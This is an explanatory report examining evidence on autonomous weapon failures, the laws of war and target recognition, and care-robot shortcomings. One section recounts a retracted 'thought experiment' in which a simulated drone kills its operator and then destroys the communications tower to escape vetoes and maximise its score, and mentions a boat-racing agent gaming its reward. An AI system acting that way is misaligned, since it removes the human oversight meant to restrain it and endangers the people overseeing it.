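Early coverage made the story sound more certain than it was. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), published two days after the story broke, reported that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, but added "if true". In August, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traced the claim to Kokhanovskyy and noted that the government in Kyiv had not confirmed it and was unlikely to. Officially, Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

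A Tom's Hardware article on Zaporizhzhia lends the account a little support. It reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and seems to attribute this to Fedorov. If he did say it, a former defence minister has backed the drone maker's story in outline, though he may have been referring to the same test, and he gave no evidence that outsiders could examine. A drone maker also gains from a reputation for weapons that work. But Kokhanovskyy was describing something that Ukraine's own rules forbid, at an event its embassy had arranged, and people seldom invent that sort of thing. The test probably took place, but he is the only source for the details.

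Kokhanovskyy described no malfunction, but ten drones set out and the crews found three things they had hit. The rest may have struck the same truck, missed, crashed, or run out of power without finding a target. He doesn't say, and without video from the drones there may be no way to find out. Flying over the site afterwards could reveal bodies and wreckage, but not whether one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender, or what else the drones had scored as a target and failed to hit.

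One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That would explain why it was a one-off, but so would Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, reported by Tom's Hardware. However, other officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

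Many articles place the first such attack earlier still, in Libya in March 2020, when forces allied with the UN-backed government were driving General Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. Their source is a single passage in the UN report accompanying the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the panel as writing that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until there is something to attack and then crashes into it.

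This was a case of a machine choosing whom to kill only if a Kargu-2 took part in the attack, was flying in its autonomous mode, and hit and killed somebody. Even the Kargu-2's involvement is uncertain, because the panel's use of "or" leaves open the possibility that piloted aircraft did all the hunting. Investigators did find the remains of a Kargu-2 in Libya, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, but it was unclear who had deployed it.

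The wreckage does not show whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously either, because operators can also fly it by hand, as KPBS (2021) noted. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link, which is relevant but does not establish what they did in a particular attack. KPBS also pointed out that the panel never explicitly says the autonomous weapons killed anyone, though Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) read the same passage as implying that they probably did.

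Zachary Kallenborn, the weapons researcher whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* drew attention to the passage, wrote that if anyone died in an autonomous attack, it would likely be the first known case. Later retellings often leave out the "if". The evidence is weakest for Libya among the three wartime cases, because the Zaporizhzhia account is supported by hardware and the Chasiv Yar account at least comes with a named person who says that the drones worked alone.

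### Boats and aircraft that failed in trials

US trials of uncrewed craft have produced more failures that can be checked, partly because journalists could obtain videos and internal reports. None of the accidents below involved a machine choosing a target. They are relevant because autonomous weapons also have engines, radios and control software that can fail, and because some of these craft are meant to carry weapons.

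On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing a drone vessel out of a harbour in California when the drone vessel's engine came on. The drone vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention, from the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) later said a person had sent the command, but the Navy had not confirmed this.

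A month later, two drone boats collided in another Navy test off California. One of them, built by Saronic, stalled without warning. While officials tried to fix the software, a boat from a rival, BlackSea Technologies, ran into it at speed, rode up over its deck and dropped back into the water. David Jeans of Reuters, who obtained videos of the collision, cited one source with direct knowledge of both accidents, who attributed them to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

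The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Jeans on the accidents. Two people told him the Pentagon had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

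In May 2025, the Navy was launching 30 boats running Lattice, the autonomy software of the American defence company Anduril, when they rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. Crews spent the night towing them ashore and finished at nine the next morning. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, quotes at length. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, puts the number that went idle at more than a dozen. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military.

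A boat that stops at sea is an obstacle, even if going idle looks like the equivalent of holding fire. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, much as the stalled Saronic boat did in July. Whether a way of failing is safe depends on what else is moving nearby, and designers have to work out beforehand what is safe for the whole group of machines.

Anduril's aircraft have also had accidents. At a Florida air base in November 2025, one of its Altius drones nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and a second spiralled to earth in a separate test, according to an Air Force summary quoted in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In January 2025, a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, crashed during US Army training in Germany. In a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, Anduril blamed a rotor problem that it had since fixed, and an Army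 spokesman said the Ghost X had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold. More seriously, Ukrainian soldiers complained that the company's Ghost drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

Anduril does not deny most of this. It replied in part to The Daily Upside's list of mishaps, "We do fail … a lot", and it regards failure as the purpose of testing. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company also accused some outlets of building a story out of a handful of setbacks. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested in Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* that established competitors were trying to hurt the company.

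Anduril has a point about testing, since a programme with no crashes is probably not testing rigorously. But a handful of setbacks is a low failure rate only if there were many flights.

The causes given for these accidents are ordinary, such as a stray command, a bad rotor or two suppliers' programs that failed to communicate. Nobody has blamed a learned policy, though one could still have contributed, because several of the causes remain unpublished. These trials provide little evidence that autonomous weapons will fail mainly through exotic errors of machine vision.

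### The simulated drone that killed its operator

The best-known story of an AI drone failing describes an event that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* quotes his remarks.

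The story spread widely, but on June 2 the Society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters that the service had not run any such simulation, according to Task & Purpose. Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible.

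He may be right, and simple arithmetic explains why the story was so easy to believe. If there are ten missile sites worth one point each and the operator forbids attacks on four of them, a drone that obeys scores 6. A drone that first kills the operator can attack all ten and scores 10. With a 5-point penalty for killing the operator, that plan scores only 5, so obeying is better. But wrecking the tower carries no penalty and brings the score back to 10. Penalising one shortcut leaves the next one open because the objective still gives no points for staying under someone's control.

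An imagined scenario can establish this by logic, without an experiment, and can give engineers something to test for. There are also real examples of software exploiting a badly chosen score. In 2016, OpenAI reported that an agent playing a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same bonus targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the race.

A scenario cannot establish how likely its outcome is. For a drone to learn Hamilton's trick, the simulator would have to let it attack the operator and the tower, and stop the vetoes when either was gone. The drone would have to discover the trick often enough during training to learn from it. Then the engineers would have to miss the problem and install the trained system on a real aircraft. Each of these could happen, but a scenario that assumes all of them is no stronger as evidence than those assumptions.

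It also involves a different kind of machine from the ones documented in the field. The Molniya's software, as investigators describe it, recognised a few kinds of object. Nothing in that description suggests that it kept a running score for the mission or had any representation of an operator who might object. The drone had no antenna, so no operator could have vetoed a strike.

### What nobody has counted

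Nobody has published how many times armed forces have used autonomous drones, so their failure rate can't be calculated. If the July 6 strike in Zaporizhzhia was one of 30 such flights, one flight in 30 killed civilians. If it was one of 3,000, the rate was a hundred times lower. Ukraine's claim of a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes doesn't supply a rate, because it gives no starting number and covers technology that includes terminal guidance. Even for trials in the United States, Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

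The known cases are not a representative sample. Outsiders learned about the Russian software partly from drones that failed to detonate, which can reach investigators nearly intact, whereas an explosion destroys much of the evidence. When a drone attacks an empty field or a burnt-out truck, nobody is there to report it. Governments publicise the enemy's attacks on civilians and their own side's hits on tanks. Small Wars Journal observes that weapons operating with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

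A useful record would list every launch, including those in which the drone found nothing, and state what the software selected and what was actually there. Of the wartime cases, only the Chasiv Yar test has even a reported number of launches, and that number comes from Kokhanovskyy's account. Investigators learned as much as they did about the Zaporizhzhia case because the drone's computer was unencrypted.

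## What does target recognition leave out?

The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone may have recognised a propane tank correctly. But whether anyone could lawfully attack that tank depended on facts that a picture of a tank doesn't show, such as whose vehicles filled up at the station and who lived next door.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, specifies which facts matter to whether an attack is lawful. Its fullest statement is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, though it accepts many of the rules as binding custom. The duties fall on the people who plan and launch attacks, so the weapon itself does not have to reason about the law. But the person who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit or when. Either that person must know enough at launch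 for the attack to remain lawful until impact, or the weapon must sense what has changed since.

### Four legal rules and the facts they need

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Under the Protocol, an object is military if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature. Most buildings contribute only through their use, which can change while the building looks the same. A school that housed soldiers in March may hold pupils again in April. A weapon that matches shapes, heat and movement to a target profile can pick out the school, but it can't establish who is using it now.

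The rule is harder to apply to people. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection only while they do so, so a person can be a lawful target and then regain protection within hours, without looking any different. When in doubt, attackers must presume that someone is a civilian. A detector's score does not measure this doubt, since a score of 0.98 for "person with a rifle" does not show whether the person is a soldier, a police officer or a farmer.

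Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The expected harm depends on who is nearby, including people indoors or about to come round the corner, and the advantage depends on what the attack is meant to achieve. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an enemy column is approaching it, but none once the column has turned back. By evening the attacker's own troops may need the bridge, so hitting it would be unwise even if no civilians were near. Software that only recognises bridges produces the same output in all three situations.

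A second detector that looks for people could supply part of the missing information. Search-and-rescue teams already use such software. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a preprint from an American high school, tested three detectors on two sets of aerial photographs. It simulated nine conditions, such as smoke, rain and low light, at three strengths. On the unaltered daylight photographs, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. In the strongest simulated low light, equivalent to a dim dusk, they found none of the 337 people in one set or the 1,097 in the other. On 300 real night photographs, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Those photographs showed lit city streets unlike its training scenes, so darkness may not fully explain the result.

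A weapon that treated "no people detected" as "no people present" would have gone ahead with an attack in nearly all of these cases. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an empty result looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped working. They recommend thermal cameras for night searches. Such cameras would also help a weapon detect people at night, but not people behind walls.

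The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to give effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Applying this rule requires knowing the alternatives, such as whether a smaller warhead or a later attack would work, and getting updates as circumstances change. A drone without a radio link cannot receive word that a ceasefire began ten minutes after launch, or that a convoy of evacuees has stopped beside the target.

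The last rule forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Whether the rule applies depends on the person's intention and physical condition. From above, a soldier lying motionless in a field to aim a rifle can look identical to one who is bleeding to death.

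A system trained only to recognise objects does not represent any of these facts. Developers can add some, for example by loading a map of hospitals and schools to avoid, but the map only shows how each building was being used when somebody last checked.

### When real targets are rare

Recognition is also less trustworthy in some places than in others, even at the narrow task of telling targets from everything else, because the base rate varies. The base rate is the share of the objects a system examines that really are targets.

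Suppose a detector finds 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects as targets. The table shows its results for 1,000 objects at a front line, where 500 are targets, and 1,000 objects in a town, where 20 are targets.

| | Front line | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 500 | 20 |
| Other objects | 500 | 980 |
| Correct alerts (95% of targets) | 475 | 19 |
| False alerts (5% of other objects) | 25 | 49 |
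| All alerts | 500 | 68 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 95% | 28% |

The detector's error rates are the same in the town as at the front. It still finds 19 targets in 20, but the town contains so many other objects that the 5% it mistakes for targets outnumber the real ones. A drone that attacked the first object to trigger an alert would hit a real target 95% of the time at the front but only 28% in the town. If the last target had left the town before the drone arrived, every alert would be false.

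The same result follows from the odds. A real target is 19 times as likely to trigger an alert as another object is (95% divided by 5%), so an alert multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 19. At the front the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1, but in the town they start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 19 to 49. For alerts in the town to be right 95% of the time, the detector would have to flag about one in 980 of the other objects instead of one in 20. Developers could move towards that by raising the alert threshold, but the detector would then miss more real targets.

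The example favors the detector by assuming that the rate of false alerts is 5% in both places. The rate would probably be higher in the town, which has a greater variety of objects than a stretch of front. On the other hand, information from outside the detector can raise the base rate. If a scout saw a tank enter a yard five minutes ago, a tank-shaped object in that yard is far more likely to be a tank than one chosen at random. Many recognition tests also provide little information about false alerts, because every picture contains one of the objects the model is supposed to name.

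### How well do models recognise military objects?

Armies seldom publish tests of the software in their weapons, so the public evidence comes mostly from research models. A fielded system may have better training data than these models, or it may run on a weaker computer.

A European consortium that included arms makers and the Dutch research institute TNO asked whether free, publicly available models were good enough to detect and recognize targets. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of model on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles in France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so no model could have trained on it. The researchers measured average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct.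 The best model scored 29.3 out of 100 when a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. On small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

These scores understate the models somewhat, because some errors consisted of drawing the box round a tank without its gun barrel. But the test was easy in another respect, because it put tanks and family cars into a single class, "vehicle", as the civilian training pictures didn't separate them. It therefore didn't measure distinction between military and civilian vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training images. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best model's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on ground-level images from 29.7 to 21.9.

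Training a detector on military vehicles helps much less when the vehicles look different from those in the training pictures. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on ordinary pictures and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles, which were mostly close-ups taken from the ground with the vehicles clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart, which matters when the two sides drive different types. Adding computer-generated camouflage to the training pictures raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. Pasting black bars over the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain did not depend on realism.

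Accuracy can also vary widely within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos of Ukraine. It named the kind of vehicle correctly in 81% of the pictures from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. They link the differences to video quality. An army that had tested the model only on the first and third videos would not have known that its accuracy could fall as low as it did on the second.

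Radar works through cloud and darkness, but a network trained on radar images can still learn the wrong cue. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured something close to the tale of the network that learned the weather instead of the tanks, which probably never happened. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared models on a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A modern network identified 99.1% of them correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin border of ground, and retrained the network. It still got 73.3% right, when guessing would have given 10%. The ground in the training and test images was so alike that the network could often identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

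The same preprint shows that relying on such a cue can hurt accuracy when the scene changes. On a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle, the network was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from the places where it had trained, but 22.8% of the time in new places. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new places to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A model trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and scored 16.8% in the new places.

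Accuracy also depended on the angle of view. With the same amount of training data, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. At the 45-degree gap, a vehicle type with no reference images at the right angle was identified less accurately if most other types had them, because the network usually mistook it for one of those types. An army's reference library is likely to be uneven in this way, with good images of common vehicles and few of rare ones.

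Some changes are less damaging. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer radar set, reports that existing models performed well after a switch to another radar band, but not in new scenes or after large changes of angle. Developers can also adapt a model to a new region. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that synthetic aerial images improved detection in unfamiliar areas by 4–23% over training on the original area alone. Such adaptation requires knowing where the system will be used. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe could still do badly in the tropics, because repeated tuning may fit it to the test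 site.

People also change the scene. Armies hide vehicles and build decoys, and residents of a town under attack cover, move and repair things for their own reasons, so an earlier test score may no longer reflect how accurately a system recognizes targets.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

Tests like these cover only changes that somebody thought of. *Known Unknowns*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that some failures will always escape them. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data its developers used. War is harsh and changeable, and enemies interfere on purpose, so the data will sometimes fall short. Failures will follow, but nobody can know in advance which ones. Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable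 and unforeseeable" in a statement from UNIDIR.

Soldiers can watch for a recognition failure if testing has revealed it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a camera that confuses trees with civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to suspect the error until after the shooting. The article also describes a 2020 demonstration in which an executive boasted that an algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, while the video marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

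Much of the published evidence concerns foreseeable conditions. Anyone could have predicted that a rescue drone would fly at dusk or that an army would camouflage its vehicles. The standard test sets left such conditions out, and the remedy is to test them.

Holland Michel's argument is stronger for combinations of conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested nine conditions one at a time, each at three strengths, which made 27 altered versions of each set of photographs. If each condition can be absent or present at any of the three strengths, there are 4^9, or 262,144, possible combinations, even without varying the terrain or the people. Alblas and colleagues accept that nobody can test a vision model on every possible input. Some failures will therefore remain undiscovered, and their number depends partly on how varied the weapon's surroundings are.

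### Do limits on place, time and target type close the gap?

Commanders can control that variety, and the main reply to Holland Michel relies on this. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from a military system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of its use usually matter far more. The ICRC has recommended such limits for years, and they recur in treaty proposals.

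Limits on area, time and target type let a person supply facts that the weapon can't sense. If commanders confine a weapon to an area that civilians have left, they largely settle who is nearby, and a larger share of the objects it detects will be real targets. A short time limit helps because a survey of the area is more reliable after ten minutes than after ten hours. Restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature removes most doubt about whether a target is in military use. But these limits help only as far as the commander's information is right, and they work much better for some targets than for others.

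An interceptor aimed at other drones is the favourable case. Its target has no crew who could be wounded or surrender. The engagement lasts minutes, and a government can close the airspace to civilian traffic. If 80 of every 100 flying objects are then hostile drones, an alert from the detector in the example raises the odds that an object is hostile from 4:1 to 76:1, so about 99% of alerts are right. In open airspace, where only 2 in 100 objects are hostile and the rest are birds, police drones and hobby aircraft, the figure drops back to 28%.

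Interceptors still detect drones poorly in bad weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a detector on videos of drones filmed from the ground, with artificial fog added at ten densities. The detector's average precision, on a strict measure, fell from 56.7 out of 100 in clear air to 37.3 in the thinnest fog and 2.2 in the thickest. A version trained partly on foggy images scored 40.8 in moderate fog, compared with 8.8 for the original. It scored only 9.3 in the thickest fog, and about five points less than the original in clear air.

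Real fog might impair detection less, because the simulated fog was densest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread the fog evenly, the original detector scored 11.4 at the highest density. The errors were mainly missed drones. A missed drone can kill the people the interceptor was protecting, but missing a drone is different from mistaking a civilian for a target.

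Even in this case, the interceptor may be unable to identify whose drone it is chasing, since both sides can fly the same commercial model, and it has no information about what the wreckage will fall on. Restricting a weapon to machine targets can also fail. Holland Michel told Popular Science that if such a weapon ends up targeting people because its data about a building are incomplete, everyone is "back to square one". For an interceptor over open country or sea, though, commanders can supply most of the information its camera doesn't capture.

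A weapon that targets people is the hard case. Suppose commanders release one over a stretch of trenches that every civilian left months ago. Limiting the weapon to that area helps greatly with distinction, because nearly everyone there is a soldier. It doesn't protect soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering, and they are most likely to be where the fighting is. If 20 of 1,000 people in the area are out of the fight, a weapon that attacks everyone it recognises as a person will wrongly attack all 20, even if it recognises people perfectly.

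Developers could train a second model to recognise surrender and make the weapon hold fire. If that model recognised 95% of surrenders and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, it would spare 19 of the 20 people surrendering and 49 soldiers who were still fighting. Many commanders would accept that trade-off, so such a model would be an improvement on having none. But the 95% is an assumption. None of the detectors in the tests above has a label for surrender, and the private European footage that Liezenga and colleagues used had only two labels, "person" and "vehicle". Pictures of people surrendering to drones are also scarce, and developers can't safely stage real surrenders.

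Surrender is also harder to define than a type of vehicle. Raised hands are the familiar sign, but a man with a broken arm cannot raise both, and someone may instead drop a weapon, kneel, wave a cloth or walk slowly towards the drone. Whether these acts mean surrender depends on what happens before and after them, and a model that scores single frames doesn't use that context. Soldiers have faked surrender in order to attack, which is a war crime. Fear of this gives an army a reason to require strong evidence before the weapon holds fire, but a higher threshold would spare fewer of the people who are really surrendering.

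In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. The surrender worked because sailors watching the drone's video understood the signal. Someone facing a small attack drone with no radio link may have only seconds to surrender, and no person is watching who could understand the signal.

Some people object to autonomous weapons however accurate they become. Privacy International (2026) quotes the objection that the weapons "target people as patterns of data and objects", and extends the concern to policing and border control. Detecting surrender more accurately would not answer this objection, because it applies to any machine that sorts people for attack.

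Most other targets fall between these two cases, as the table shows.

| Target | What sensors can often establish | What they leave open | What limits can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming drone | Shape, speed and direction | Whose it is, and what lies below | Closed airspace and a short engagement answer most of it |
| Tank | That it is a tank, and perhaps which model | Whether the crew has given up, and who is nearby | An empty area deals with bystanders but not with the crew |
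| Fuel store or other building | The kind of structure | Its use today, and who is inside | Someone can check beforehand, but the answer soon goes out of date |
| Person | Presence, posture, sometimes a weapon | Status, intention and injuries | An area without civilians helps with status only |

A time limit also protects people less well than objects. A fuel store that serves an army will probably still serve it ten minutes later, but a soldier can be shot or surrender within seconds. When several drones attack the same trench, the first explosion may wound people whom the next drone must then spare.

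## How do care robots fail at physical help and monitoring?

A care robot's sensors also miss much of what determines whether an action is safe. A camera can locate a resident's forearm but doesn't show that her skin tears easily, that her shoulder hurts, or that she has forgotten why a machine is holding her arm. A carer learns these things by asking her, knowing her, and feeling her arm stiffen.

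The table lists the physical tasks in rough order of risk, followed by fall detection, which involves no physical contact. Most of the failures listed are predicted from the task rather than taken from accident records, because few people have used these robots outside trials and few accidents have been recorded.

| Task | What is hard to model | Resulting failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching and pouring | Clutter, moving liquid, a person reaching in | Collision, spill or scald |
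| Feeding | Swallowing, spasms, a turned head | The fork hits teeth or gums, or the next bite comes too soon |
| Dressing | Painful joints, frail skin, loose cloth | A sleeve snags and the robot keeps pulling |
| Walking support | Sudden weakness, confusion, a change of direction | The robot moves on when the person stops, or gives support too late |
| Lifting and transfer | Pain, frail skin, shifting weight, a carer stepping in | Slip, crushing or a drop |
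| Fall detection | Slow falls, furniture, changes in the room | Missed fall or false alarm |

### Fetching and pouring

In August 2026, the Tokyo company ZEALS announced the D1, a wheeled humanoid robot 129 centimetres tall, priced from 5 million yen (about $32,000). It is meant to prepare and carry items and help serve meals, among other jobs (スミーレ, 2026, *準国産ヒューマノイド「D1」登場 “あのロボット”と同じ129.3cmのコンパクトボディ*). By mid-September, there were reports of a trial at Hospitalment Bunkyo Sendagi, a private care home in Tokyo.

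The fullest account is *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01. The D1, a humanoid robot, recognised spoken commands and delivered objects, but repeatedly failed to pour liquid from a glass jug. The jug wobbled as the arm lifted it, the arm trembled throughout the pour, and liquid spilled frequently. Technicians at the trial admitted that the robot was still far from practical use.

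A post on a Chinese portal, 凤凰网's *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026), describes the same shaking and failed pours but doesn't mention spills. According to its headline, the robot couldn't lift the jug, but the text describes an unsteady lift. Both accounts are reposts, and neither identifies a Japanese report or names a witness. The care home is real, and its operator, 桜十字, lists 50 places there in its *有料老人ホーム重要事項説明書* (2026), but that confirms only the setting. The trial probably went roughly as described, though outsiders can't check how many pours the D1 attempted.

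Nobody has published a cause either, and it is unclear from the two accounts whether a learned policy, hand-written code or a remote operator was moving the arm. Weight alone is unlikely to be the cause, since each arm can lift up to 5 kilograms, according to Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026), and a full two-litre glass jug weighs perhaps 3 kilograms.

Delay, which caused major problems in Chen and colleagues' simulations, is a more likely cause of the trembling, because HK01 also reports slow responses throughout the test. An arm that corrects the jug's tilt too late overshoots, then corrects in the other direction and overshoots again, which looks like trembling. Pouring makes the arm harder to control because the liquid sloshes and the jug gets lighter as it empties.

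The same robot did better at simpler jobs elsewhere. Infobae reports that a hospital in Nagoya had it guide visitors and clear dining-room tables in late August. A photograph in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows it carrying dishes on a tray. In March, ZEALS tested a different humanoid, the Unitree G1, for three days at the University of Tsukuba Hospital. ZEALS (2026) called the test a success, but the company was judging its own work, and the tasks were walking, avoiding obstacles and making deliveries.

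A robot that reliably delivers a cup may still be unable to fill it. A pouring test also may not account for how much harm a spill would do. Water spilled on a table is a nuisance, but hot tea on a lap can scald, and a wet floor can make someone slip.

Robots making deliveries in care facilities have to get around walking frames, trailing blankets and people who step into their path. Fixed features such as doors and ramps also differ from those in ordinary homes. The Japanese start-up Enactic is training its planned assistant robot, Ena, on the doors and ramps of care facilities, as its engineer Yusuke Toki explains in ITmedia NEWS's *介護現場の人手不足を補う「ヒト型助手ロボット」 遠隔で利用者見守る最新テクノロジーも* (2026). That should reduce distribution shift between buildings, but it won't help with a walking frame that someone has just left in a doorway.

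### Feeding and dressing

A feeding robot has to bring a fork to a moving face. The food can block the camera's view of the mouth just before the bite, when a cough or spasm matters most. Swallowing is even harder to sense. Some people with swallowing difficulties inhale food without coughing, so a camera and a force sensor on the fork may both fail to detect that the robot should wait before giving the next bite.

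Trials with disabled people have been small but encouraging. *Feel the Bite* (2024), by Jenamani and colleagues at Cornell University, describes a robot that places food inside the mouths of people who can't lean forward to take it. It combines camera images with force readings and responds differently to a deliberate bite and an involuntary spasm. The robot fed 13 people with a range of medical conditions.

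Nanavati and colleagues at the University of Washington tested another feeding robot outside the laboratory in 2025. Six people with motor impairments ate with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, where it picked up about 80% of bites of the main dish. One of them then used it at home for five days and ten meals. He sometimes ate in bed or in low light, which interfered with the robot's default behaviour. He still managed every meal, because he could adjust the robot or control it himself.

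A success rate of 80% means about eight failed attempts in a meal of 40 bites. That may be tolerable when a failure only leaves food on the plate, but it would be disastrous for a robot that lifts people. The home trial also relied on a user who noticed each problem, understood it and operated the controls. Many care-home residents with dementia couldn't do that. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that Cornell has since placed a feeding robot in a home for a month, but it gives no results.

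When a robot dresses someone, the cloth hides the arm, so the robot has to infer where the elbow is. In *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had a robot pull a sleeve onto the arms of 17 volunteers in 510 attempts. On average, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm's length. An average like this can include many attempts that covered the whole arm and some in which the sleeve caught at the elbow. The volunteers also held their arms still during the tests.

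A 2025 follow-up by an overlapping group let 12 people move their arms during 264 attempts. The robot used force readings as well as vision, and it completed more of the task than earlier methods did. This is progress on the snagged sleeve problem, because a rising force can reveal a snag that the camera can't see. But a tight cuff and a stiff, painful shoulder can produce the same force reading, and the robot needs to stop and ask only when the shoulder is the cause.

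### Supporting and lifting a person

When someone walking with a robot pauses, the robot has little time to work out whether she is tired, about to turn, or about to faint. An object dropped from hip height, about one metre, reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, and a robot travelling at half a metre per second covers about 23 centimetres in that time. A person whose knees buckle usually falls more slowly, but to prevent the fall the robot still has to be beside her already and able to bear her weight at once.

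E-BAR, a prototype that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2025, takes this approach. It has handlebars that surround the person and airbags to catch a fall, and its base weighs about 100 kilograms to keep it from tipping over. That much weight would also hurt someone if the robot rolled over their foot. A person operated the prototype by remote control, so it doesn't yet show whether software can interpret the pause.

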